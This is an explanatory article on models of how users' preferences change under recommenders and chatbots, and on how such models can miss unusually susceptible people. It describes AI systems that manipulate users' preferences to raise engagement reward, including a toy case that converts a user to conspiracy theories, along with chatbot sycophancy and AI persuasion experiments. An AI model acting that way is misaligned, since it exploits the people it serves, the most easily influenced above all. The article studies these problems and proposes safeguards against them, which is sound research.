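# Models of the average user's changing preferences, and the manipulation of unusually susceptible people

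## What is a preference-dynamics model, and what is it used for?

A preference-dynamics model predicts how a person's preferences will change given what a system shows or says to them. Researchers build such models for systems that interact with the same person repeatedly, such as a recommender that picks videos or news items, or a chatbot that someone uses every evening. The system adapts to the person's responses, and the person's preferences change in response to the system. For example, someone who is regularly shown cycling videos may come to like cycling more, which makes it easier for the recommender to pick videos they will like.

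This matters for AI safety because developers usually train these systems to raise some measure of user satisfaction, such as clicks, viewing time or ratings. A system can do that by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. A user called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points of reward the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the system earns 100 points for each one it shows him after that. A system that plans three or more steps ahead, and adds up the reward from Bob's reaction at each step, gets the most reward by converting him.

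Several proposals for removing this incentive use a preference-dynamics model to work out how a person would have changed without the system's influence. If the model fits typical users well but fits a few very easily influenced people badly, the protection could be weakest for those people. How likely that is depends on how researchers build and test the models.

### The rule of change

Write $u_t$ for a person's preferences at step $t$ and $a_t$ for what the system shows or says at that step. The system picks $a_t$ by its policy, which is the rule by which it chooses what to show or say, given what it has observed. Write $\gamma$ for the person's susceptibility: how far their preferences, beliefs or ratings move in response to a given influence. A preference-dynamics model is then a rule of the form

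$$u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t, \gamma),$$

usually with some randomness added.

The simplest version comes from Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, who wanted the rules to rest on effects that psychologists had already found in experiments. One of these is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Describe both the person's tastes and the item by lists of numbers (so much sport, so much politics), and call the item's list $v_t$. The rule is

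$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,(v_t - u_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Each exposure closes a fraction $\gamma$ of the gap between what the person likes and what the system showed. If a recommender shows the same item ten times, the gap closes by just under 10 percent when $\gamma = 0.01$ and by about 97 percent when $\gamma = 0.3$.

Other models use different rules for how preferences move. In Curmei and colleagues' model based on operant conditioning, people move towards items that turned out better than they expected and away from items that turned out worse. In their model of hedonic adaptation, people drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system shows. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) makes the movement proportional to how much the person already likes the item, so disliked items push preferences away. In that model, a step size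 $\eta$ takes the place of $\gamma$.

It is tempting to read $\gamma$ as a personality trait, and that is only partly right. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03. So the size of the response also depends on how the influence arrives. (Both figures are averages over participants.)

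A preference-dynamics model for chatbots has to track more than preferences. Carroll et al. (2024) replace the preference vector with a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what the system does, including beliefs and emotions. Their model gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) keeps beliefs and preferences separate. It also separates the system's action from the design of the interface around it, because designers control the interface directly. In all of these models, the system can't observe preferences directly and has to infer them from what people click, say or rate.

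### Whose susceptibility?

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) describes two broad approaches to getting the rule. The modeller can borrow one from the existing literature, as Curmei and colleagues did, or learn one from data. Either way, the modeller also has to decide how $\gamma$ varies between people, and there are three common choices.

The easiest approach is to give every user the same $\gamma$. A modeller who fits this $\gamma$ to all users' data together gets a pooled model, which describes the typical user best.

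A modeller can also predict $\gamma$ from what the system knows about a person, such as their history, traits or situation. Curmei and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a music service might use a higher $\gamma$ for people who have music on in the background. The predicted $\gamma$ then differs between users, but the model is still pooled, because one function fitted to everybody produces all the predictions. Two people with identical records get the same $\gamma$, even if one is far easier to sway.

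A per-user model has parameters specific to one person, or at least an estimate of that person's susceptibility, written $\gamma_i$ for person $i$. It needs enough evidence about that person to estimate $\gamma_i$ precisely.

Simulations can skip this difficulty because the researcher assigns the numbers. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) draws each simulated user's stubbornness at random between 0 and 0.5, and the recommender's influence on that user between 0.2 and 0.8. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, give each agent a sensitivity to personal recommendations and ask what a recommender can guarantee when that sensitivity is uncertain. Some newer simulators have no explicit $\gamma$. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model writes a first-person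 psychological profile for each user from past behaviour, plays that user, and revises the profile as recommendations come in. How easily recommendations influence the simulated user then depends on how the language model plays the part, and nobody has set or measured that susceptibility as a number.

### Penalising change that would not have happened anyway

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-developed attempt to learn the rule from data and use it against manipulation. The method starts from a log that recommenders already produce, which records the list of items offered to each user and the item the user picked each time. The log doesn't record preferences, so to infer them the paper assumes a known choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on a list.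 A neural network then takes a user's history of lists and picks and returns a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The network is trained to return distributions that, when put through the choice formula, give a high probability to the user's actual next pick.

A designer can use the trained network to test a recommender before deploying it. The new recommender chooses a list based on a user's history, and the designer samples the user's pick from the network's forecast. The designer then adds the list and the pick to the history and repeats the process. The average of many such runs is a forecast of how the new recommender would change that user's preferences.

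A forecast does not show whether a change in preferences is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to decide this by measuring departures from two reference points that they are prepared to treat as safe. The first is the user's initial preferences. The second is the natural shift, which is how preferences would have changed under a harmless baseline. Ideally, the baseline would be a person who had direct access to all content, could take it all in, and had no recommender choosing for them. No such person exists to collect data from, so they use a recommender that shows random items instead.

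The objective then scores the item a user picks at each step three times:

$$\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) \;+\; \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) \;+\; \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

Here $\hat r_t(\cdot)$ is the engagement the item would earn from a user with the preferences in brackets. The three terms use the user's current preferences under the policy $\pi$, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had by now under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count, and the experiments weight all three equally. A recommender that changes users' preferences and then satisfies the new ones does well on the first term and badly on the others. The sum is therefore an anti-manipulation objective, which is a training objective meant to remove or penalise a system's incentive to change users' preferences.

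Carroll and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated users because they could check inferred preferences against true ones only in simulation. A preference in the simulation is a direction on a circle, and the users start out clustered around 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, which lets a recommender earn more engagement from them, especially near 270. Most users drift towards 80 degrees under random recommendations, but a recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards long-run reward) with no penalty drives them to 270. For the learned model, the researchers simulated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training.

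The table gives total scores per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories and calculated from the simulated users' true preferences.

| How the recommender learned | Engagement | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| On the simulated users themselves, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| On the simulated users themselves, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |
| On the learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | 3.36 |
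| On the learned model, with penalty | 5.48 | 15.52 |

The first two rows show the main result, but they come from training with access to the true law of preference change, which no real designer would have. More encouragingly, the penalty works about as well in the last two rows, which are closer to practice.

However, the penalised recommender was trained on that same sum, so a large rise in the sum mostly confirms that the training worked. The loss of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, is also about 30 percent in the first pair of rows.

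A less visible problem is that a real designer would have to use the learned model to score recommenders as well as to train them. Scored that way, the unpenalised recommender in the third row gets 7.17, roughly double its true 3.36, while the penalised one gets 15.15, close to its true 15.52. The penalised recommender still ranks higher, but the learned model greatly overrated the recommender that shifted people most, in a simulation where every user followed the same law.

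The law adapts an economic theory in which people choose new preferences partly for convenience. Curmei and colleagues object that the 2022 paper does not discuss whether this theory is relevant to recommenders.

### Rewarding only what does not pass through preferences

The penalty adds terms that oppose the incentive to change people, but the incentive remains. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove it. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action, and users' preferences are one of their main examples.

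The method uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the system's action to whatever it affects and on to the reward. A system can have an incentive to control preferences only if some path of arrows leads from its action, through the preferences, to the reward. The designers remove this path by calculating the reward during training as if preferences had developed the way they would have after some default action. The system is still rewarded for showing an item that suits a person with those preferences, but not for changing the person's actual preferences.

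In their smallest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent can shove the person into the river and take the short path for a reward of 10, or take the long way round for a reward of 1. An ordinary agent shoves the person. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still blocking the path, so it gains nothing by shoving and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent will use the short path. A recommender trained this way would likewise adapt to a change in a user's taste once it had happened, even if its own recommendations had caused the change as a side effect.

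Everything hangs on what "would have developed" means, which Farquhar and colleagues call the natural distribution. They offer three ways to estimate it:

- **Policy baseline.** Pick a policy that people trust and simulate how preferences would evolve under it. They regard this as the most principled option, but it requires a simulation of the whole system good enough to support the counterfactual.
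- **State baseline.** Write down a rule for how preferences tend to move from where they are now, without specifying any policy.
- **Fixed state.** Assume that preferences stay put. This is reasonable if one can record them and expects little change.

They compared all three in a recommender simulation that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The policy baseline was a recommender choosing at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article strengthens slightly at every step, and the fixed state was the users' starting preferences. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and none caused a meaningful loss of accuracy. They slowed it by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. The simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, so even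 random recommendations cause some drift.

Even an inaccurate estimate of the natural distribution removes the incentive to manipulate, as long as the estimate does not depend on the system's own action. A pooled model that is badly wrong about an unusual person therefore gives the system no new incentive to manipulate her. With the penalty of Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, an error in the predicted shift directly changes the score.

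But a system with no incentive to change someone can still change them, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might qualify, because "most people are able to think critically and independently" under influences from many directions. Even if that is true of most people, it could be false of a susceptible minority, a small share of users who are much more easily influenced.

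The natural shift has weaknesses as a standard even when it is estimated perfectly. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper defines it for one person, as the distribution of paths that person's evaluations would take if the system did nothing. The paper treats both 2022 proposals as versions of a single objective built on this definition. A system pursuing that objective does not try to help people develop further than they would have alone. It can also still push them somewhere they would not have gone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it, so an assistant that scores its actions by his natural preferences will urge him into poetry, and he will be miserable. Kanwal and Tran respond to difficulties of this kind by accepting that influence is unavoidable and placing limits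 on it, including on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

### What "average" means in these tests

Carroll and colleagues' network uses each person's own history to make a forecast for that person, so it models more than an average user. In principle, it could learn to detect from a few early picks that someone's preferences are shifting fast, and forecast that they will keep doing so. The model is pooled in the sense that it uses one set of network weights, fitted to everyone's choices, for all users.

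The experiment does not show whether a preference-dynamics model would pick out an unusually susceptible person, because none of its simulated users were unusually susceptible. The closest thing to susceptibility in the simulation is a "mindset flexibility" parameter, $\lambda$, which is 0.9 for every user, according to the appendix on the experimental details. The users differ in their starting preferences and in random draws, but their preferences all change by the same rule.

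Carroll and colleagues checked their model of natural preference shifts at the level of the population. They took 1,000 simulated users under random recommendations, ran the model 1,000 times with no user history as input, and compared the two overall distributions of preferences. The distributions look alike. This is good evidence that the model describes the population well, but the model could still make large errors about particular people.

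Another appendix tests predictions for individual users. The network infers each user's starting preferences from the log and predicts what those preferences would have become under random recommendations. The researchers then compare the prediction with what the simulation produces for the same user. The network does somewhat worse on this task than on the others. The results are average losses and accuracies, so they would not show whether the errors fall mainly on a few people.

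To calculate a natural shift, the method estimates a person's starting preferences from their log and then runs the model forward from that estimate alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information about the rest of the person's internal state. Two people who began with the same tastes, one stubborn and one easily led, therefore get the same natural shift. This caused no problem in a simulation where everybody had the same $\lambda$. With real users, the method would measure a system's influence on the easily led person against a forecast made for people who shared only their starting tastes.

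The test by Farquhar and colleagues has the same gap. Their ten types of user like different things, but all share one preference update rate, 0.003. Giving one simulated user in twenty a different rate and reporting that group's results separately would have been a small change to either experiment, but neither team reports trying it.

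## How can a model that is right on average miss the people most easily influenced?

Suppose that 98 percent of a platform's users have a susceptibility of 0.01 and the other 2 percent have a susceptibility of 0.50. Under the mere-exposure rule, one exposure to an item moves an ordinary user's tastes 1 percent of the way toward the item, and a susceptible user's tastes half of the way. Only experiments can show how much real people differ, but these invented numbers let us calculate what a pooled model gets wrong.

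A pooled model with a single $\gamma$ for everybody fits one-step data best at the mean:

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.0198.$$

That estimate is correct for the average user, but it is about 25 times too low for a susceptible user and twice as high as it should be for everyone else. The model predicts that after ten exposures a user will have moved 18 percent of the way towards the item. Ordinary users will actually have moved just under 10 percent, and susceptible users 99.9 percent. The average will be about 11 percent, so by then the model is wrong about the average too. It overestimates the average because susceptible users soon have almost no distance left to move.

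### Half a percent of prediction error

Developers usually judge a model by its error on data that they held back from training. Say that each observation is one exposure to an item one unit away from the user's tastes, followed by a noisy measurement of the shift, and that the noise has a variance of 1. The variance of susceptibility across users is

$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times (0.50 - 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0047.$$

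The pooled model's expected squared error is therefore 1.0047. Knowing every user's true susceptibility would reduce it to 1, an improvement of slightly less than half a percent.

A large platform could still confirm that such a gain is real with a few thousand held-back observations. But someone would first have to build the better model, and then decide that half a percent was worth pursuing. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 2 percent, whose error falls by about 19 percent. Scoring that group separately would make the problem obvious, but the developer would have to know who is in it.

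The result depends heavily on the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, knowing each user's susceptibility would cut the error by 32 percent, and ordinary validation would detect the difference. The example's warning therefore applies only where a single click or rating is weak evidence of how far someone's preferences have moved.

### Pulling estimates towards the mean

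Separate estimates of each user's susceptibility are unreliable at first, because the plain average of one user's measured shifts is mostly noise. With ten observations from each of 1,000 users, about 10 of the 20 susceptible users will have an average above 0.50, but so will about 59 of the 980 ordinary users, by chance.

Statisticians deal with this by partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the population mean, and pulls harder when there is less data about that person. The pull is known as shrinkage. The standard version starts from a normal prior, which means that before looking at anyone's data the modeller assumes that susceptibility follows a bell curve. With the mean and variance from the example, and $\bar y_i$ for the average of person $i$'s $n$ measured shifts, the estimate is

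$$\hat\gamma_i = 0.0198 + \frac{0.0047\,n}{0.0047\,n + 1}\,(\bar y_i - 0.0198).$$

For a susceptible user whose measurements average 0.50, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.04 after ten observations and 0.25 after 200. It takes about 1,800 observations to reach 0.45. If the damage happens within the first ten exposures, the estimate rises far too slowly.

Shrinkage is reasonable because it reduces the average error over all users, and nearly all users are ordinary. But it makes predictions worse for the few people who really are unusual, and the overall benefit is tiny. After ten observations per user, partial pooling lowers prediction error by about 0.02 percent compared with the pooled model.

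A mixture prior fits the example better than a bell curve. The modeller assumes two kinds of user, with 98% at 0.01 and 2% at 0.50. Data about a person change the probability that she belongs to the susceptible class, and the estimate for her is the average of 0.01 and 0.50 weighted by that probability. The table compares the two priors for a user whose measurements average 0.50.

| Observations | Estimate with normal prior | Estimate with mixture prior |
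|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After ten observations the mixture is no better, because a high average is still more likely to come from an ordinary user whose measurements happened to be high. By 50 it is much better. But susceptible users' measured averages vary around 0.50, so the model would still class about a quarter of these users as probably ordinary at that point. At 100 observations it would misclassify about one in twenty.

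The mixture model's performance depends on having the right classes. Suppose another user's true susceptibility is 0.25, and her measurements average 0.25. That is slightly closer to 0.01 than to 0.50, so the model keeps classifying her as ordinary, and after 200 observations it estimates her susceptibility at about 0.02. The normal prior, though slow to adjust, gives 0.13.

In *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026) sorted Netflix users into hidden classes, such as those looking for something new or rewatching old favourites. Working at Netflix, they inferred these classes from behaviour before an experiment began, then estimated the effect of new recommendation models in each one. Their theory assumes that the number of classes is right, that people in the same class respond alike on average, whatever else is in their histories, and that the histories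 differ enough to tell the classes apart. In the experiment, every variant had clear positive effects on heavy users, but there was little evidence of benefit among less active users and those who mostly rewatch.

Lan and colleagues also show that assigning each user to the most likely class and then comparing averages blends the classes' effects. If half of the users labelled susceptible were really ordinary, the measured shift in that group would be 0.255 instead of 0.50. They correct for this by using the class probabilities to recover each class's effect. The correction can't help if susceptible people behaved like everybody else before the system began to influence them, because nothing in their histories would then distinguish them.

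### Limits on the average shift

Now suppose that the developer gives up on finding susceptible users and simply limits the total influence. The rule is that the average user may not move more than 0.02 of the way towards whatever the system promotes. All three of these policies comply:

| Policy | Shift of ordinary users | Shift of susceptible users | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure for everyone | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0198 |
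| One exposure for susceptible users only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Seven exposures for susceptible users only | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |

Even the first policy, which treats everyone alike, produces half its total shift in 2 percent of the users. The third converts those users almost completely, has no effect on anyone else, and gets the same score as the first. A limit of 0.02 on the average cannot rule out complete conversion of 2 percent of the population. Safety scores averaged over many simulated users, like those that Carroll and colleagues report, can also hide large shifts concentrated in a few users.

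One could instead limit the shift among the worst-affected users. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) develops a measure of this sort for experiments, the average effect on, say, the 10 percent of people whom a change affects worst. For the 2 percent of users who shift most, this measure would be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.99 under the three policies, which would reveal the problem with each.

Researchers can't observe a treatment's effect on an individual, because each person in an experiment gets only one version of the treatment. But they can calculate the average effect in the worst-affected group that recorded characteristics can define. The people who are actually worst affected must do at least as badly on average.

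Kallus tried this on a randomised trial of job counselling in France, estimating the effect of replacing a privately run programme with a publicly run one. On average, re-employment within six months rose by 1.22 percentage points, although the 90 percent confidence interval included zero. Using a long list of recorded characteristics, the method found a group of about 56 percent of participants for whom the average effect was negative. Not everyone in that group can have been worse off, because a change with a positive overall effect on a yes-or-no outcome harms fewer than half of the people. Using only age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region, the method found no significant risk. The people and the programmes were the same in both analyses, so the results differed because the second had fewer characteristics with which to distinguish people.

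### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Better records help, but only up to a point. Suppose a flawless randomised experiment, with an unlimited number of users, compares a new policy with the old one. Each user's outcome is either good or bad, depending, for example, on whether they are glad a month later that they used the system. Good outcomes rise from 90 percent under the old policy to 92 percent under the new one.

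Here are two populations of 100 people that would produce this result:

| Outcome under the old and new policies | Nobody harmed | Eight harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Good under both | 90 | 82 |
| Bad under old, good under new | 2 | 10 |
| Good under old, bad under new | 0 | 8 |
| Bad under both | 8 | 0 |

The experiment measures the totals for the old policy and the new, which are the same in each column. It can't measure the rows, because no user goes through the same month under both policies. A larger sample would only make the estimates of 90 and 92 more precise.

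Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the limits of what such data can establish. Write $\mu_0$ for the rate of good outcomes without the change and $\mu_1$ for the rate with it. Without further information about the people, the fraction negatively affected lies between

$$\max(\mu_0 - \mu_1,\; 0) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(\mu_0,\; 1 - \mu_1).$$

If 90 percent of people have a good outcome under the old option and 92 percent under the new one, the data are consistent with the new option harming any fraction of people from 0 to 8 percent. Kallus also proves that the data alone can determine this fraction only in degenerate cases, where the outcome for people with any given set of characteristics is certain under at least one of the two options. A change with an average effect of zero therefore can't be assumed harmless. If the click rate is 50 percent under both versions of a page,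 the new version might have affected nobody, or it might have put off everyone who would have clicked before and attracted everyone who wouldn't have.

Real data can leave the share of people harmed very uncertain. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a trial of a stroke treatment that improved outcomes at every level of the scale. From these data, the share of patients whom the treatment did not harm could be anything from 37.8 to 100 percent.

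This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which enough observations eventually revealed a person's susceptibility, because that calculation assumed many measurements of the same person, a known rule of change and a fixed susceptibility. A standard experiment with one outcome per person has none of these. Trying both policies on the same user does not easily solve the problem, because the first policy may change the user's preferences before the second begins.

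### Narrowing the range

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Split the users into two equal groups, and suppose that good outcomes fall from 98 to 90 percent in one and rise from 82 to 94 percent in the other. The overall figures are still 90 and 92 percent, but now at least 4 percent of all users must be worse off. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) proves that dividing people more finely never widens the true range, and that four well-chosen groups narrow it as much as the recorded characteristics allow. In the French data, Kallus found that adding characteristics raised the minimum harm above zero for the switch from private to public counselling, which proved that some people would be worse off.

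Comparing average effects between groups is not a substitute for these bounds. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, give an example of a drug with the same average effect, 0.6, in two groups. In one group it helps 80 percent of people and harms 20 percent. In the other it helps 60 percent and does nothing to the rest. The conditional average treatment effect, the average effect among people with the same observed characteristics, is the same for both groups even though the drug harms people in only one of them.

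Narrowing the range further requires assumptions about how a person's two possible outcomes are correlated. Wu and colleagues show that if the correlation is not negative, the upper limit falls to $\mu_0(1-\mu_1)$, or 7.2 percent in the example. That assumption is often reasonable in medicine, since healthy patients tend to do well with or without a drug. It is less obviously safe for manipulation, because a trusting person might do best with an honest assistant and worst with a manipulative one, which would push the correlation toward negative.

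Combining several experiments can sometimes reveal the share of people harmed when a single experiment can't. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, assume that people who would have had the same outcome without the change respond to it in the same way, on average, in every experiment. Suppose that in a second experiment, on a less contented population, the change raises the share of good outcomes from 50 to 76 percent. Only one pair of rates then fits both experiments: with the change, 56 percent of those who would have done badly without it do well, as do 96 percent of those who would have done well anyway. In the first experiment, the change therefore harms 4 percent of the 90 percent who would have done well without it, or 3.6 percent of everyone.

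Splitting one experiment in two doesn't help, because both halves have the same starting rate. With three or more experiments, researchers can check whether one pair of response rates fits them all, although a good fit doesn't prove the assumption that the rates are the same in every experiment. That assumption looks doubtful for an AI system, because a population with a different starting rate may also differ in how easily the system can influence it.

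Some statisticians doubt that the share harmed should guide decisions. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) report that Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the ordinary rule of adopting a treatment when its average effect is positive. Dawid and Senn, along with Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, object to measuring harm against a default of doing nothing, and point out that the share harmed is usually unknown. Watson and Beckers set the first objection aside and answer the second by arguing that a decision may need only the worst case. In the 90-to-92 example, the worst case is ten people helped for every eight harmed. The experiment therefore justifies the change only for someone who counts a harm as less than 1.25 times as important as a benefit.

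The share of people harmed can be above zero even when a change does nothing, if outcomes depend partly on chance rather than on a fixed response in each person. For example, if everyone has a 90 percent chance of a good outcome with or without the change, and the two outcomes are independent, 9 percent of people would do well without it and badly with it, and would count as harmed. A positive share harmed is therefore not enough to show that a susceptible minority exists. Showing that requires evidence that the same people respond strongly again and again.

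Even a correct estimate of an intervention's total effect can hide opposing effects. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm that an intervention does directly from the harm that it does by changing something else first, and derives bounds for each, including for continuous outcomes. In one example, the direct effect harms half of the people and the indirect effect harms the other half, but nobody is worse off overall because the other effect offsets the harm in each case. A recommender could cause indirect harm by changing a user's preferences. It might show someone better videos but worsen their tastes, and a measure of the overall outcome would miss the change in tastes.

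### Different causes, different remedies

The remedy depends on why a model misses susceptible people. If its inputs don't distinguish them from other users, as with the four characteristics in the French study, data on another million users won't help the model identify them. The developer has to measure something new, such as how each person's preferences responded to earlier exposures.

If the model does have that information and shrinkage is keeping the estimate too low, more observations of the same person will eventually correct it. A better prior can correct it sooner.

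Under-representation makes the shrinkage worse. Suppose susceptible people make up 2 percent of users but only 0.2 percent of the data from which the modeller estimates the mean and variance. The normal prior is then much narrower, and after 200 observations the estimate for a susceptible user is about 0.05, instead of the 0.25 it would have been with proportionate data. Kallus notes that bounds on harm also apply only to the population in the study. Reweighting the data corrects for under-representation if recorded characteristics explain who is missing, but it isn't enough if susceptibility itself does, for instance because easily influenced people declined to take part.

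Reporting only averages is the easiest of these faults to correct, since a developer can also publish the shift at the 98th or 99th percentile. But percentiles of a model's predictions show only the differences between users that the model represents. If a pooled model gives every user a susceptibility of 0.0198, its predictions will have a narrow spread even if some users are far more susceptible than that.

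Using an average matters little if people differ little. If susceptibilities ran from 0.015 to 0.025, using a pooled value of 0.02 would put the effect of one exposure off by at most 0.005 of the gap. Averages are also harmless when everyone's total response over all their exposures is mild, even if it is much milder for some than for others. If both susceptibilities in the example were divided by 100, ten exposures would move a susceptible user only 5 percent of the way. But 1,000 exposures would move the same user 99 percent of the way, and an ordinary user less than 10 percent.

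## How unevenly is susceptibility spread among real people?

The 2 percent of users who were fifty times as susceptible as everyone else were an invented example. Evidence about real people comes from experiments and from records of deployed chatbots. In experiments, researchers measure how much an AI system influences volunteers, but few volunteers are likely to be in a crisis. Chatbot records cover hundreds of millions of people, including some who are very unwell, but they show signs of distress, which don't necessarily mean that someone is easily influenced.

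### Who gives way in experiments

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The analysis included 123 students in the first experiment and 386 people recruited online in the fourth, some of whom acted as advisers. The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations in total.

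In the first three experiments, participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to who gave way to the adviser. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three, each standard deviation increase in score was associated with a rise of 3.9 percentage points in the adviser's success rate. Most of this association came from one of the ten subscales, need for cognition, which measures how inclined someone is to think hard about things. People one standard deviation higher on that subscale gave way 3.9 percentage points less often. After correction for testing ten subscales, the link between need for cognition and the success rate was just short of significant (p = 0.054), though its link with changes in confidence was significant. No other subscale had a significant link after correction.

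People who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but advisers persuaded them just as often as others.

A slope of 3.9 points is modest. If scores follow a bell curve and the relationship is a straight line, the top 2 percent of scorers would give way about 9 points more often than the average person, which is far from a fifty-fold difference. However, an imperfect questionnaire understates the slope and misses any form of susceptibility it doesn't cover.

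The situation made a bigger difference than the questionnaire score. In every experiment, people gave way less often when they had been confident of their answer. Among people who started out right, a language model's fitted success rate falls from 82 percent at 50 percent confidence to 60 percent at 90 percent. Feedback also made people harder to persuade. In the third experiment, an assistant argued for the wrong answer four times in a row with some participants, then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they felt sure of. It succeeded with 21 percent of those who had learned after each conversation that it was wrong, and with 48 percent of those who had not.

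A more direct test for a susceptible minority would be to check whether the same people keep giving way. Five conversations are too few to tell whether any one person is unusually susceptible. If everyone had the same 60 percent chance of giving way in each conversation, about 8 percent would still give way in all five.

A researcher can estimate how much susceptibility varies across a population without estimating any one person's susceptibility accurately. If some people really are easier to sway, those who shift a lot in one conversation will tend to shift a lot in the next, and the researcher can estimate the variance from the strength of that tendency. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has data that might support such an estimate. Three of its four experiments, on political attitudes, contain 16,088 conversations with 4,055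 people, or about four each. The paper's main statistical model lets people differ in how much they tend to agree, but assumes that each kind of persuader has the same effect on everyone. Letting that effect vary between people would give a first estimate of the spread. Distinguishing a few very susceptible people from broad, mild variation would take a further step, since both can have the same variance.

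Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders held across 49 groups defined by such things as demographics, politics and psychology, and found a significant lead in 45. The lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue and among those who initially agreed less with the proposed stance. This is good evidence that AI's advantage is widespread, but little evidence of how unevenly susceptibility is spread, because some groups could be easier for both AI and humans to sway without any change in AI's lead.

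The effects may also last longer in some people than in others. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nearly everyone could have kept a small shift, or 5 percent of people could have kept a shift of 38 points while the rest went back to their old views.

### Heavy users and trusting users

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked at whether people who use AI a lot are easier to lead astray. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some of them then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it.

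The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the reverse. The effect was larger among participants who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02).

The result suggests that frequent users are more susceptible in terms of $\gamma$, because the chatbot changed their choices more. The change may well have done them good, since chatting reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Someone who readily takes good advice can have the same $\gamma$ as someone who readily takes bad advice.

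The result is also about group averages. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. That gap can shrink even if the chatbot pushed a few people further in the direction they already leaned. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap was no longer clearly different from the gap without a chat, but this doesn't show what happened to individuals either.

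Trust is a poor marker of susceptibility, although a system could easily ask people about it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice in 61 percent of the final conversations.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar gap. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. It did not reliably change how right they thought they were, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

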